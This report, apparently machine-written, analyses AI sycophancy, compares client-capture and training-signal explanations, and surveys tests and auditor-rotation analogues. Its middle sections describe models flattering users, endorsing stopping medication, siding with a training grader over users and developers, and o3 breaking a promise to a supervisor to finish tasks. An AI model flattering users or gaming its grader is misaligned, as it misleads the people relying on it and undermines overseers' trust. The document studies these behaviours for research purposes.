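# Which fixes for AI sycophancy assume that the AI is captured by its client

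## Sycophancy, client capture and the difference that matters for a fix

Sycophancy in an AI system is a tendency to agree with or flatter a user when the facts or sound judgment do not support it. In a well-known case from April 2025, a user of OpenAI's ChatGPT described a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious replies from the same model, GPT-4o, including one that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update behind these replies within days.

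Some plans deserve praise, but the merits of this one did not earn the verdict. The problem also appears in models newer than that version of GPT-4o. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found unearned praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's responses on moral reasoning and 67.7% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced it in 41.9% of moral-reasoning responses but only 1.3% of responses on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry. Most of the praise was for the user's answer, and little was for the user's intelligence or effort. The study did not include business plans, but like moral questions they have no answer key, so their rate of unearned praise is probably closer to the rate for moral questions than to the rate for chemistry.

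One explanation for why an AI assistant praises a bad plan is client capture, in which the assistant bends to the user it serves as an auditor or lawyer sometimes bends to a client. Another is that the model learned during training, from the pooled judgments of many people, that agreeable answers score well. In that case the individual user has almost no role, and anyone who described the same plan in the same words would have received much the same praise. Loosening the tie between assistant and user would address the cause under the first explanation but not under the second.

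### What client capture means

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A lawyer's principal is normally the client. An auditor's is less clear. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out that auditors are hired and paid by the organisations they audit, and can be fired by them, while shareholders and others rely on the result. AI models have several principals at once. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, lists Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users.

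Dinovitzer, Gunz and Gunz (2015), in *The Changing Landscape of Corporate Legal Practice*, define client capture as a client having so much economic power that it, in effect, takes over the professional's independent decisions. They credit the phrase to Kevin Leicht and Mary Fennell, and their example is the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Enron may not have mattered greatly to Andersen's income as a firm, but it was all-important to David Duncan, the partner who ran the audit.

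*Previous and Prospective Career Mobility, Client Capture, and Compromised Professional Judgment* defines client capture somewhat more widely, so that any form of dependence on certain clients can cause it. In this report, client capture means a professional's loss of independent judgment through dependence on, or closeness to, a particular client. A lawyer who flatters every client alike may be a poor lawyer but isn't captured, because the flattery doesn't come from ties to a particular client.

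The same study shows what capture looks like when it does occur. American patent lawyers must disclose all the "prior art" they know of, meaning earlier work that bears on whether an invention is new, even when disclosure narrows the client's rights. Associates, whose jobs are less secure, were more inclined than partners to withhold it for repeat clients. Dependence also had more influence on lawyers who had been patent office examiners and knew how applications get approved. The lawyers' conduct thus varied with their relationship to the client, as a theory of capture ought to predict.

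In large firms the pressure is less direct. *Unpacking client capture* (Gunz, Gunz and Dinovitzer, 2014) draws on interviews with 106 Canadian corporate lawyers and concludes that the idea of one client capturing one professional is too simple. It distinguishes four forms of capture and finds that some influences on a lawyer do not come directly from the client. *In dependence* (Oakley and Vaughan, 2019) draws on 53 interviews with senior partners and others at 20 large firms working in England and Wales. It describes lawyers under pressure from competitors, clients' demands and the need for profit, as well as from a "shadow client", a third party that chooses the lawyer for someone else and pays the bill.

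The lawyers may overestimate some of this dependence. Coe Smith and Vaughan (2015) reported on the same interviews to the solicitors' regulator in *Independence, Representation and Risk*. About three quarters of the interviewees described having to accept increasingly harsh terms from clients with little room for discussion, yet four or five firms routinely pushed back and still received work. Interviews like these are good evidence of how pressure reaches a lawyer, but weaker evidence of how often it changes the advice.

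### Money and familiarity

Capture works through two channels, and fixes borrowed from the professions usually aim at one or both of them.

The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo gave the standard economic account of the money channel in 1981, and *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets it out step by step. An auditor has to learn a new client's business, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Rival firms know this when they bid, and competition drives the first year's fee below that year's cost. The winner recovers the loss in later years, when fees exceed costs. DeAngelo called these surpluses client-specific quasi-rents.

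In an invented example that ignores interest, the first audit costs the auditor 100 and earns 80, and each of the next four costs 70 and earns 75. The auditor breaks even only by keeping the client for all five years. If the client leaves after the second year, the auditor is left with a loss of 15, so a client that can threaten to leave can use that threat to influence the auditor's opinion.

But DeAngelo also argued that an auditor caught bending the rules for one client may lose the rest, so the quasi-rents from all the other clients act as a bond for good behaviour. Large firms have more to lose and should therefore be more independent. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, which the whole account assumes. The Enron case also suggests that a bond on the firm may not be enough, because the partner who makes the judgment may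 depend on one client for their own career.

Familiarity can bias an accountant even without pressure from the client. The code of the international ethics board for accountants, IESBA (2025), lists it separately from financial interest. A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest may sway an accountant's judgment. A familiarity threat arises when a long or close relationship may make the accountant too sympathetic to a client's interests or too accepting of its work. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), illustrates the difference with a chief executive's doubtful plan for a new market. An accountant might go along with the plan for the promised bonus or out of implicit trust in the chief executive.

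Familiarity is hard to police because the people affected often do not notice it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way pressures build up gradually while most professionals go on believing that their conclusions are sound. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* supports this with experiments in which participants affiliated with an interested party gave biased judgments in private as well as in public, which suggests that they believed what they reported. Steven Vaughan, in a talk covered by Legal Futures' *City lawyers "privately regulated by clients"*, suggested that some lawyers do not realise that a client has captured them, while others know it and are content.

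The channels overlap, because money can influence people through unconscious bias. In *Contingent economic rents*, an experiment with 73 audit partners, the prospect of future fees strengthened the partners' wish to keep the client and distorted how they read information before they reached a decision. IESBA also accepts that a single circumstance may create more than one threat.

An AI model collects no fee and has no career, but the company behind it does earn money from users, and Georgetown Law names the wish to make products people enjoy as one cause of sycophancy. However, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the threat of losing any one of them is negligible. The company's commercial interest influences the design of the product they all use. When an operator pays for the model and someone else talks to it, the situation is closer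 to Oakley and Vaughan's shadow client, and capture by money would predict deference to the operator rather than flattery of the user.

Familiarity has a more plausible counterpart in AI assistants. Many assistants now have persistent memory, which means the software stores notes about a user and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. These notes, at least, can accumulate over a long acquaintance.

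### How training can produce the same behaviour

The rival explanation starts with training, before the user arrives. A developer trains a model on a very large body of text and then usually fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. The model's distribution of answers at this point is its base policy. The developer then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which in its standard form works as follows.

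1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. A rater is a person or a model whose judgments of answers the developer uses in training.
2. The developer trains a second model, the preference model (or reward model), to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
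3. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that it produces answers with high scores. A penalty, with a weight usually written β, discourages it from moving too far from the base policy.

Step 3 can make an assistant flatter often even when raters only mildly prefer flattery. In a toy case, the business plan can get only two answers, one flattering and one frank, and the base policy gives each half the time. Raters prefer the flattering answer six times in ten, which corresponds to a score lead of about 0.4. With β at 0.1, the policy that best meets the objective flatters about 98% of the time. Real systems are much messier, and a heavier penalty would weaken the effect.

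None of these steps involves retaining a particular user. The raters are usually not the user who will receive the answer, and they judged answers to other prompts before that conversation began. The user affects the answer only through the text in the prompt. A model that has learned to echo the opinion in the prompt will follow the same rule when it agrees with a socialist and then with a libertarian, though each may feel that it has taken their side.

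Commercial training has more parts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and stresses that their relative weights shape the result. The April 2025 update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, said in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that this was the first time the company had used such data as an additional reward. OpenAI judged that the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

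Users did become raters through the thumbs data, but each person's approval went into a pool that shaped a model strangers would use. This is very different from an auditor softening an opinion to keep a client, even if both involve someone with an interest in approval.

The episode supports the training explanation but does not quite prove it. The behaviour arrived with an update, and OpenAI dealt with it by restoring the earlier model, without altering users' histories with the assistant. However, the update also included changes to memory, and OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

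### Which link must exist for this fix to work?

A fix for sycophancy acts on a particular cause, so it can't work where that cause is absent, even if it works well elsewhere. A fee limit, for example, assumes that the adviser's income depends on the client. Where it doesn't, the limit may cost little and do no harm, but it will not reduce sycophancy.

A relationship measure weakens the tie between an agent and a particular principal. A training-signal measure changes the pooled judgments or rewards a model learns from. The table sorts eight fixes by the link each one depends on, and describes those taken from auditing and law in their original form.

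| Fix | What it changes | Link that must exist |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Who advises the client, after a set term | Closeness or expected fees build up between one adviser and one client |
| Fee limits | How much an adviser may earn from one client | The adviser's income depends on that client |
| Independence rules | Which interests, services and personal ties an adviser may have | A specific tie to the client biases judgment |
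| Memory resets | What the system retains about a user | Stored material about this user pushes answers towards agreement |
| Rater-pool design | Whose judgments train the model | The raters' preferences reward agreement |
| Preference-model correction | How the preference model scores answers | The preference model scores agreement too highly |
| Synthetic anti-sycophancy data | The examples on which the model trains | The model has learned to let a user's views alter its answer |
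| Activation steering | The model's internal activations as it answers | Some direction in those activations carries the sycophantic behaviour |

Synthetic anti-sycophancy data consists of generated examples in which the right answer does not depend on what the user believes or wants. Activation steering adds or removes a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Neither fix assumes that the AI is captured by its client. They do not strictly assume that raters caused the sycophancy either, because both act on a tendency the model already has.

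For some fixes, it will be hard to tell whether they assume client capture. A memory reset does if it is meant to stop long acquaintance from making the model more indulgent. But the stored notes may also contain the user's opinions, and a model trained to echo any opinion in its input would echo those too. The reset could then reduce sycophancy simply by removing text, even with no client capture. Independence rules are also hard to classify. A rule that barred a developer from rewarding its model for user approval would resemble an auditors' code in its concern for who profits from a favourable opinion, but it would act only on the training signal.

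## Testing whether agreement depends on the particular user

A relationship measure can only remove the sycophancy that comes from an assistant's ties to particular users. Four tests help show how much of its sycophancy comes from those ties. Most need only ordinary access to the assistant. It makes sense to start with the easiest, which is to see how the assistant treats someone it has never dealt with.

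### Does the model flatter strangers?

The stranger test is zero-shot, so the model sees only the question, with no earlier conversation or stored memory. Judging the answers requires an outside standard, because agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong or has a bad plan.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models this way. The researchers used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature. In all 2,000 disputes, the Reddit community had decided against the person asking. The researchers calculated each model's endorsement rate, which is the share of answers that affirmed the user's action among those that clearly took a side.

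The paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is in percentage points, since the caption to the main chart labels each model's bar with the difference from a human baseline of 39%. On the advice questions, human advisers affirmed the action in 39.1% of the answers that took a side, and the models did so in 77% to 94%, according to counts in a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title. The models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points above the humans and about 2.2 times their rate. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at only 58%. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats the 49 per cent in its text, but describes the chart as showing models 38 to 55 percentage points above the baseline.

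The rate also excludes replies that took no explicit side, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies to the advice questions and 68% of the human replies. With those replies included, humans explicitly affirmed the action about 12% of the time, GPT-5 about 39%, and Mistral-7B 11%. Most of the models still affirmed the action more often than humans did, but the size of the gap depends on whether those replies are counted.

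On the Reddit disputes, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average, but guessing at random between the two verdicts would have scored 50%. Adding disputes in which the community cleared the poster would help separate sycophancy from poor judgement. A model that merely judges badly will get both kinds wrong, while a sycophantic one will mostly err in the poster's favour. It also helps to use more than one kind of question, because models can rank differently on each. Qwen had the highest rate on the Reddit disputes, at 79%, and the lowest on the harmful acts, at 22%.

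All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. The models had no relationship with these users, so any undue agreement they showed would persist despite rotation, a fee limit or a memory reset, which all work by weakening such a relationship.

If a model flatters every new user equally, the flattery comes from a general policy towards customers, and ending the relationship with one customer leaves that policy in place. This is true even though the provider may well want new users to come back, just as professionals court new clients and audit partners respond to the prospect of future fees. If a model does well with new users but its regular users still complain of flattery, the relationship is the most likely cause.

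Cheng and colleagues also studied how flattery affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that the Reddit community had decided against the poster, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those who got flattering replies rated themselves more in the right than the others did, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. Even so, they rated the replies as better and were more inclined to use the model again.

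These results may overstate the effect of ordinary flattery. The researchers told the live chatbot either to treat the user's actions as justified or to treat them as morally unacceptable, so there was no balanced version for comparison. The results still show that flattery can work at a first meeting, since the chatbot had no history with any of the participants. The "dependence" in the title refers to users relying on their adviser, which is the reverse of client capture, where the adviser relies on the client.

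### Changing the wish, then the facts

A message from an unknown user can still reveal what they hope to hear. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes testing whether that hope changes the AI's answer, which it calls preference sensitivity. Its example comes from *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in Illinois. A woman had settled a disability dispute with the insurer Nippon Life, and her lawyer refused to reopen it because she had signed a release. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT said yes and, according to the insurer's complaint, later drafted her motion to reopen the case.

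For a letter like this one, the test would go as follows.

1. Give the model the same facts and the same neutral task twice, such as "assess this letter". In one version the user hints that she hopes the letter is wrong. In the other she hints at nothing.
2. Compare the conclusions, the confidence, the legal authorities cited, the treatment of unfavourable law and the recommended action.
3. Change a fact that ought to matter, for instance by saying that she never signed the release, and see whether the answer changes.
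4. Repeat all of this over many trials and over whole conversations, because a model can pass on one question and still drift towards agreement later.

Stanford Law School treats disagreement by default as just as much a defect as reflexive agreement, and counts a refusal to engage as an answer. The possible results are these:

| Does the user's wish change the answer? | Does the relevant fact change it? | Likely meaning |
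|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model is assessing the case on its merits |
| Yes | Yes | The model assesses the case but also bends to the user |
| Yes | No | The model gives the user the answer she wants, whatever the facts |
| No | No | The model has a fixed response, which may be agreement, disagreement or refusal |

The last row matters for sycophancy because a model that praises every plan would show no sensitivity to the user's wishes, so it would pass if someone ran only the first half of the test. Changing the facts, or running the stranger test beforehand, would reveal the problem.

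A difference between the model's answers to the hinting user and the neutral user shows that the model responds to wishes in its input, whoever expresses them. The difference is not evidence of client capture, because both users are strangers. Measures that change the training signal could correct this behavior, but rotation and fee limits could not.

Researchers already use similar designs. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes studies with matched prompts that vary the user's stance but keep the task the same. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), an unsupported opinion from the user led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

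The wording of the hint also matters. *SyPS* (2026) finds that sycophancy depends on how a model responds to social cues. It warns that a single neutral prompt may understate the risk, since real users often express confidence, distress or a desire for validation. It therefore makes sense to try several hints, including one that the user is upset and one that the user is very confident.

When no fact settles a question, a tester can take a dispute between two people and have each of them ask the model about it separately. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that a model that favours both sides must be making inconsistent moral judgments, so the tester does not need to know who was right. The paper also finds that social sycophancy varies with how the model is accessed, which is a reason to test the assistant through the same route its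 users take.

### Changing the relationship while the view stays the same

The relationship test keeps the task and the user's stated view fixed, and varies how long the user has dealt with the assistant and how much the user matters to the provider. For the gag-gift plan from the previous section, every simulated user would submit the same description and say they think the idea is brilliant. The users would have zero, ten or a hundred past conversations with the assistant, and each would come in two versions, one with a free account and one representing a large corporate customer. The past conversations should not touch on the plan or the user's opinions about business, because otherwise the longer histories would also contain more hints.

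*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) has a scoring method that would suit such a test. Its SycoDrift test gives each model the same fixed context and final question, so researchers can compare answers in pairs. It also labels the validity of each user claim, so the grader can separate deserved agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correction.

A customer's importance to the provider is harder to vary than length. A model can respond to that importance only if something in its input reveals it, or if the provider gives valuable customers a different model or different instructions. A tester should therefore try different kinds of real accounts, as well as prompts that state who the customer is.

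If undue agreement is the same across all of these users, there is no relationship effect for relationship measures to reduce. If it rises with the customer's value, even among customers with no history, that would suggest capture through money, and hiding the customer's value from the model might help. If it rises with the length of the history, familiarity is only one possible cause.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) gives a reason to expect sycophancy to vary fairly little between users. Human flattery usually occurs within known roles, such as employee and supervisor, whereas the paper attributes AI sycophancy to "statistical tendencies applied across all topics and users". This argument is theoretical, and the evidence is mixed. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced student of the subject changed the rate of sycophancy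 by no more than 4.4% for any model. But *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* cites earlier work in which Hispanic personas received particularly high levels of sycophancy.

A user's expertise or ethnicity doesn't show how much they are worth as a customer. A model that is more indulgent toward some groups from the first message has a bias about those groups, which is a different problem from a tie to one client. To distinguish the two, the tester should give the new user and the long-standing user the same persona.

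### Who is being pleased?

A model that agrees with a user may be serving the grader that scores its outputs in training, rather than the user. The grader can be a preference model or an automatic check, such as a set of tests for code. When the grader rewards what the user wants, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of them it is following.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. The documents for one copy described a grader that preferred one style of Python code and users who preferred another. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

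gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For their main results, the researchers computed this gap in log-odds, which makes common and rare styles easier to compare. They also ran the same contest with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users and, as a control, with fictional EU laws about code.

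They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against every other party. In pairings without the grader, such as users against leadership, how much the model favored one party over the other changed comparatively little. Training had apparently made the model more sensitive to the grader's preferences in particular, rather than to everyone's.

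The pattern also held in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

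This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do what its grader rewards, even when its users and developers don't want that. To the extent that this happens, the client that has captured the model is the grader rather than the user, and giving the model new users would leave the grader's influence intact.

The study is much weaker evidence about everyday flattery. It covers one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues note that the same model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. The study also defined "users" as the worldwide community of programmers who work with AI tools, so it could not have detected attachment to one person. The method was least reliable at detecting loyalty to users. When the researchers trained a model to please users, their test still showed that it slightly favoured the grader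 in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to how that model was trained and to the fact that it favoured the grader from the start.

A model also doesn't need any idea of a grader to flatter users. It can learn to give agreeable answers to opinionated prompts without representing the process that rewarded those answers. So a finding that o3 attends to its grader in coding tasks is compatible with several explanations of why a chatbot praises a bad plan.

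Few practitioners can repeat this experiment, because it requires fine-tuning many copies of the model. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is a poor substitute, because the model may recognise the test. In one transcript from the study, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

### How much could ending the relationship remove?

The results of the stranger test and the relationship test fit into a simple sum:

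undue agreement with known users = undue agreement with strangers + the part that grows with the relationship.

Writing this as K = S + R, the largest share of undue agreement that ending the relationship could remove is R / K.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model agrees unduly with 30% of strangers and 36% of known users who ask the same questions. A fix that completely removed the effect of the relationship would lower the rate for known users by 6 percentage points, to 30%, which is about 17% of the undue agreement with them. A fix to the training signal could achieve the same reduction by cutting the 30 points that known users share with strangers by a fifth. If half of all conversations were with known users, the overall rate would be 33%, and removing the relationship's effect would lower it by only 3 points, or about 9%.

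A difference of 6 points is also hard to measure. Even with 1,000 independent answers from each group, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the part due to the relationship could be about 2 to 10 points. Trying 50 prompts on an old account and a new one would reveal very little about a difference this small.

The proportions in this example don't hold for every model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports memory experiments in which stored user profiles made no significant difference to GPT 5.1 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of sycophancy by 45 points, from 30%. For a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, removing the profile could reduce undue agreement more than any plausible improvement in how it treats strangers. The sum also gives every case of undue agreement equal weight. If the worst replies, such as encouragement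 to stop taking medication, came mostly in long relationships, the part due to the relationship could deserve attention even if it were small.

R is also an upper limit because a relationship effect does not prove dependence on the particular user. A history carries information, including opinions that the model would echo from anyone. It may also show that the user has sold gag gifts successfully before, which would justify some of the extra optimism, and the grader should not count that part as undue. Even the length of the input can matter, since Jain and colleagues found that unrelated synthetic conversations raised agreement in some models.

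A tester can separate these causes by having a stranger paste the long-standing user's facts and opinions into a first message, with enough other text to make it as long as that user's past conversations. If the stranger gets the same undue agreement, the information or the length was responsible. If the long-standing user still gets more, something else in the past conversations is adding to it, perhaps a friendly tone that the model continues.

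That remaining difference would justify trying a memory reset, but it would not show that the model depends on the user. Researchers could test dependence more directly among the patent lawyers in the previous section by comparing associates with partners, whose jobs are more secure. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent is to give two customers identical histories and see whether the assistant agrees more with the one who is worth more to the provider.

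## Rotation and limits on the length of a relationship

Rotation limits how long an adviser can work for the same client, whether or not anyone has found fault with the work. In auditing, partner rotation replaces the person who leads the audit but keeps the same firm, while firm rotation brings in a different firm. Users of AI assistants can do something similar by starting a new conversation or switching to another model. But the benefit of rotation is hard to establish even for auditors, and studies disagree about which kind produces it.

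### How rotation ought to help

A new auditor has not spent years working with the client's managers, and so has less reason to take their figures on trust or to repeat last year's checks out of habit.

Rotation between firms also reduces the value of future fees. In the invented example from the first section, an auditor spent 100 on a first audit that earned 80, then made a surplus of 5 in each of the next four years. Suppose the law limits the engagement to three years. A firm can then recover only 10 after the first year, so it will bid no less than 90 for the first audit. After that audit, it has 10 to lose by displeasing the client, instead of 20. The limit also raises the average yearly cost from 76 to 80, because the expensive first audit happens every three years instead of every five. Rotating only the partner doesn't change how much the firm has to lose, because the firm keeps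 the client.

The successor may also check the old work. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, describe an "embarrassment effect", in which partners take more care because someone else will soon see what they missed. A successor from the same firm is a weaker threat, because exposing a colleague's mistakes could damage the firm they both work for.

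### The rules in force

The US securities regulator, the SEC (2003), bars partners who lead an audit from serving the same listed company for more than five consecutive years, and other audit partners for more than seven. The five-year limit comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse. A 2026 copy of the US Code on the website CustomsMobile still has a subsection on partner rotation. The United States has no equivalent limit for audit firms. The audit oversight board raised the idea of one in 2011 and received 684 comment letters, most of them opposed. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid such a limit.

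The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) requires listed companies, banks and insurers to rotate both their audit firms and their key audit partners. It remains in force, with amendments up to January 2024. A firm may normally stay for ten years and must then wait four years before returning. Member states can allow 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if it appoints joint auditors. Article 17, as reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, limits key audit partners to seven years. Member states may set shorter limits, and the Netherlands requires partners to leave after five years.

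### Does rotation make auditors more independent?

*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies published between 2000 and 2022. The findings favoured rotation in 43 studies, went against it in 41, were neutral in 33, and differed between partner and firm rotation in 11. This tally doesn't account for the size of each effect, so the near tie does not mean that rotation has no effect.

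Most of the studies looked at audit quality. Only 12 dealt mainly with auditor independence, which is what matters for client capture. Their results were favourable overall, but experiments found that firm rotation gave no advantage over partner rotation. In Indonesia, one study found that rotation made auditors more independent, while others found that audit quality fell under firm rotation and improved after the country dropped it. Both findings can be true if a new auditor is more independent of the client but knows less about it.

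Much of the evidence against firm rotation is indirect. Of the 80 studies that dealt only with firms, 52 came from countries that had never required rotation. In the United States, researchers usually compared clients by how long they had kept their auditor, and found better audits in longer relationships. But those companies and auditors had chosen to stay together, so the results are little help in predicting what happens when they are legally required to separate.

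Italy allows a more direct comparison, because it has required firm rotation since 1975 and added partner rotation in 2006. Horton and colleagues looked for signs of manipulated earnings from 2006 to 2012, such as abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that a company's business does not explain. These measures fell by 26% to 36% when the partner changed. Changing the firm produced no further improvement. One possible reason is that the disruption of a new firm cancels out the benefit of a new partner. Another is that partners are careful only because they know an outside firm will eventually take over, in which case firm rotation improves audits even before the firm changes. Italy never had partner rotation alone, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

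A wider European study suggests the opposite. In *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, Federsel used 6,103 annual reports from companies in 29 countries to test whether new auditors focus on different topics. Auditors there must list their key audit matters, the topics that needed the most attention. On average, 37% of these topics were new after a change of firm, compared with 22% after a change of partner and 19% when neither changed. After adjustment for differences between companies, a new firm raised the share of new topics by 18 percentage points and a new partner by only 3.

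The new list of topics is not necessarily better, since the new firms dropped about as many topics as they added and Federsel did not measure whether they caught more errors. Still, the difference between rotating firms and rotating partners is relevant to AI. Federsel's explanation is that partners in one firm use the same standard methods and often work with much of the same team, so replacing one of them does little to change what the audit examines.

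### What leaves with the old auditor

The usual objection to rotation is that the departing auditor takes years of knowledge about the client with them. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld, 2020) studies a good case for testing whether this loss does harm. Many Dutch companies changed audit firms early because they expected a national law that never took effect, and 74 of the 114 listed companies in the study did so at least once between 2012 and 2016.

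The summary of the Dutch study reports a higher probability of errors in first-year audits, but this is based on opinions from a survey of auditors, companies, regulators and investors, not on a count of errors. Of about 170 respondents, 57% agreed that the risk of deficiencies was higher in the first year, and 18% disagreed. The researchers also checked seven indicators in the companies' annual reports, and only one was statistically linked to rotation. Profit warnings and write-downs were less common in the outgoing auditor's final year. This does not fit well with the embarrassment effect, which predicts a stricter final audit, though de Jong and colleagues accept that it could have other causes.

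The survey also suggests that rules can make auditors more independent without improving their audits. Seventy per cent of respondents thought the EU rules helped reduce familiarity, but only 39% thought they raised audit quality. One said that an auditor needs three years to understand a client properly. Competition for prestigious clients may make the first year worse by lowering fees when the work is hardest. Audit fees at the largest Dutch companies fell by an average of 9.4% in the year a new firm arrived, while at other listed companies they rose by 16.3%.

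Setting different limits for the firm and the partner can cause another problem. Under Italy's current rules, a firm can stay for nine years and a partner for seven, so if the first partner serves a full term, the second has only two years left. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality among clients whose partner had the shorter term. They had predicted this, reasoning that such a partner has less to gain from learning the client's business and doesn't inherit enough of what the previous partner knew. The finding is an association, but it suggests that an end date can weaken the incentive to do good work as well as the incentive to please.

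### Starting again with the same model

An AI model's answer depends on its weights, the numbers fixed in training, and on its input. The input includes the conversation so far, any stored memory, and instructions from the developer or operator. Each way of switching replaces some of these components and keeps the rest.

| Switch | What it replaces | What usually stays |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | The earlier messages | The weights, the instructions and any stored memory |
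| Another instance of the same model | The running copy, and the earlier messages unless the user pastes them in | The weights and often the instructions |
| Newer version | Some or all of the weights | The developer, and probably much of the training method |
| Another company's model | The weights, the developer and the instructions | Whatever the two companies' training has in common |

Suppose someone has spent 40 messages refining the gag-gift plan with an assistant that had mild doubts at first and now calls it brilliant. The earlier messages may have caused some of this change, since a long run of shared enthusiasm makes another enthusiastic reply more likely. Starting a new conversation removes that influence, but the software may add its stored notes about the user to the new conversation. A new conversation also can't remove the undue agreement that Cheng and colleagues found in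 models talking to strangers.

A second instance is another running copy of the model. A user may treat its agreement as independent confirmation from a second adviser, but it has the same weights as the first copy. If both receive the same input under the same settings, their replies differ only by chance.

If the model praises this plan 80% of the time, two copies will both praise it 64% of the time. A majority of three copies will praise it about 90% of the time, so a user who takes a majority vote is more likely to be flattered than one who asks a single copy. A user could instead treat one frank answer out of three as a warning. That would catch the problem in about 49% of cases, but it would also raise false alarms about good plans whenever one copy happened to be harsh. Regenerating the first model's opening answer would work just as well, because the copies are all the same model,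 whereas the partners in Federsel's study were different people.

A second instance can still be useful if it gets a different question. Asking it for the most likely reasons the plan would fail, without saying whose plan it is, may produce a franker answer. The improvement then comes from the question, and the first instance would probably have answered it the same way at the start of a conversation.

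The other two benefits of rotation don't carry over well to AI either. An instance earns nothing from a user's return, so ending the conversation doesn't deprive it of future fees. It can take a later review into account only if its input mentions one or its training rewarded answers that stood up to review. Training a model that way would be a training-signal measure.

### Newer versions and other companies' models

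A newer version can have a better or worse disposition, because the developer has changed the weights. The sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 was an update, so a policy of always moving to the latest model would have increased sycophancy.

A fixed term adds little because a new version's behavior depends on how the developer trained it, and the time a user spent with the old version doesn't affect that training. It makes more sense to repeat the stranger test whenever a new version arrives and, where the provider allows it, to keep the old version until the new one passes.

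Moving to another company's model is the closest counterpart to firm rotation and changes the most, but the two companies may have trained their models on similar text and then rewarded them for pleasing similar raters. When the 11 models in Cheng and colleagues' study took a side on personal advice, all of them endorsed the user's action far more often than human advisers did, so someone who switched between them would still have received indulgent advice.

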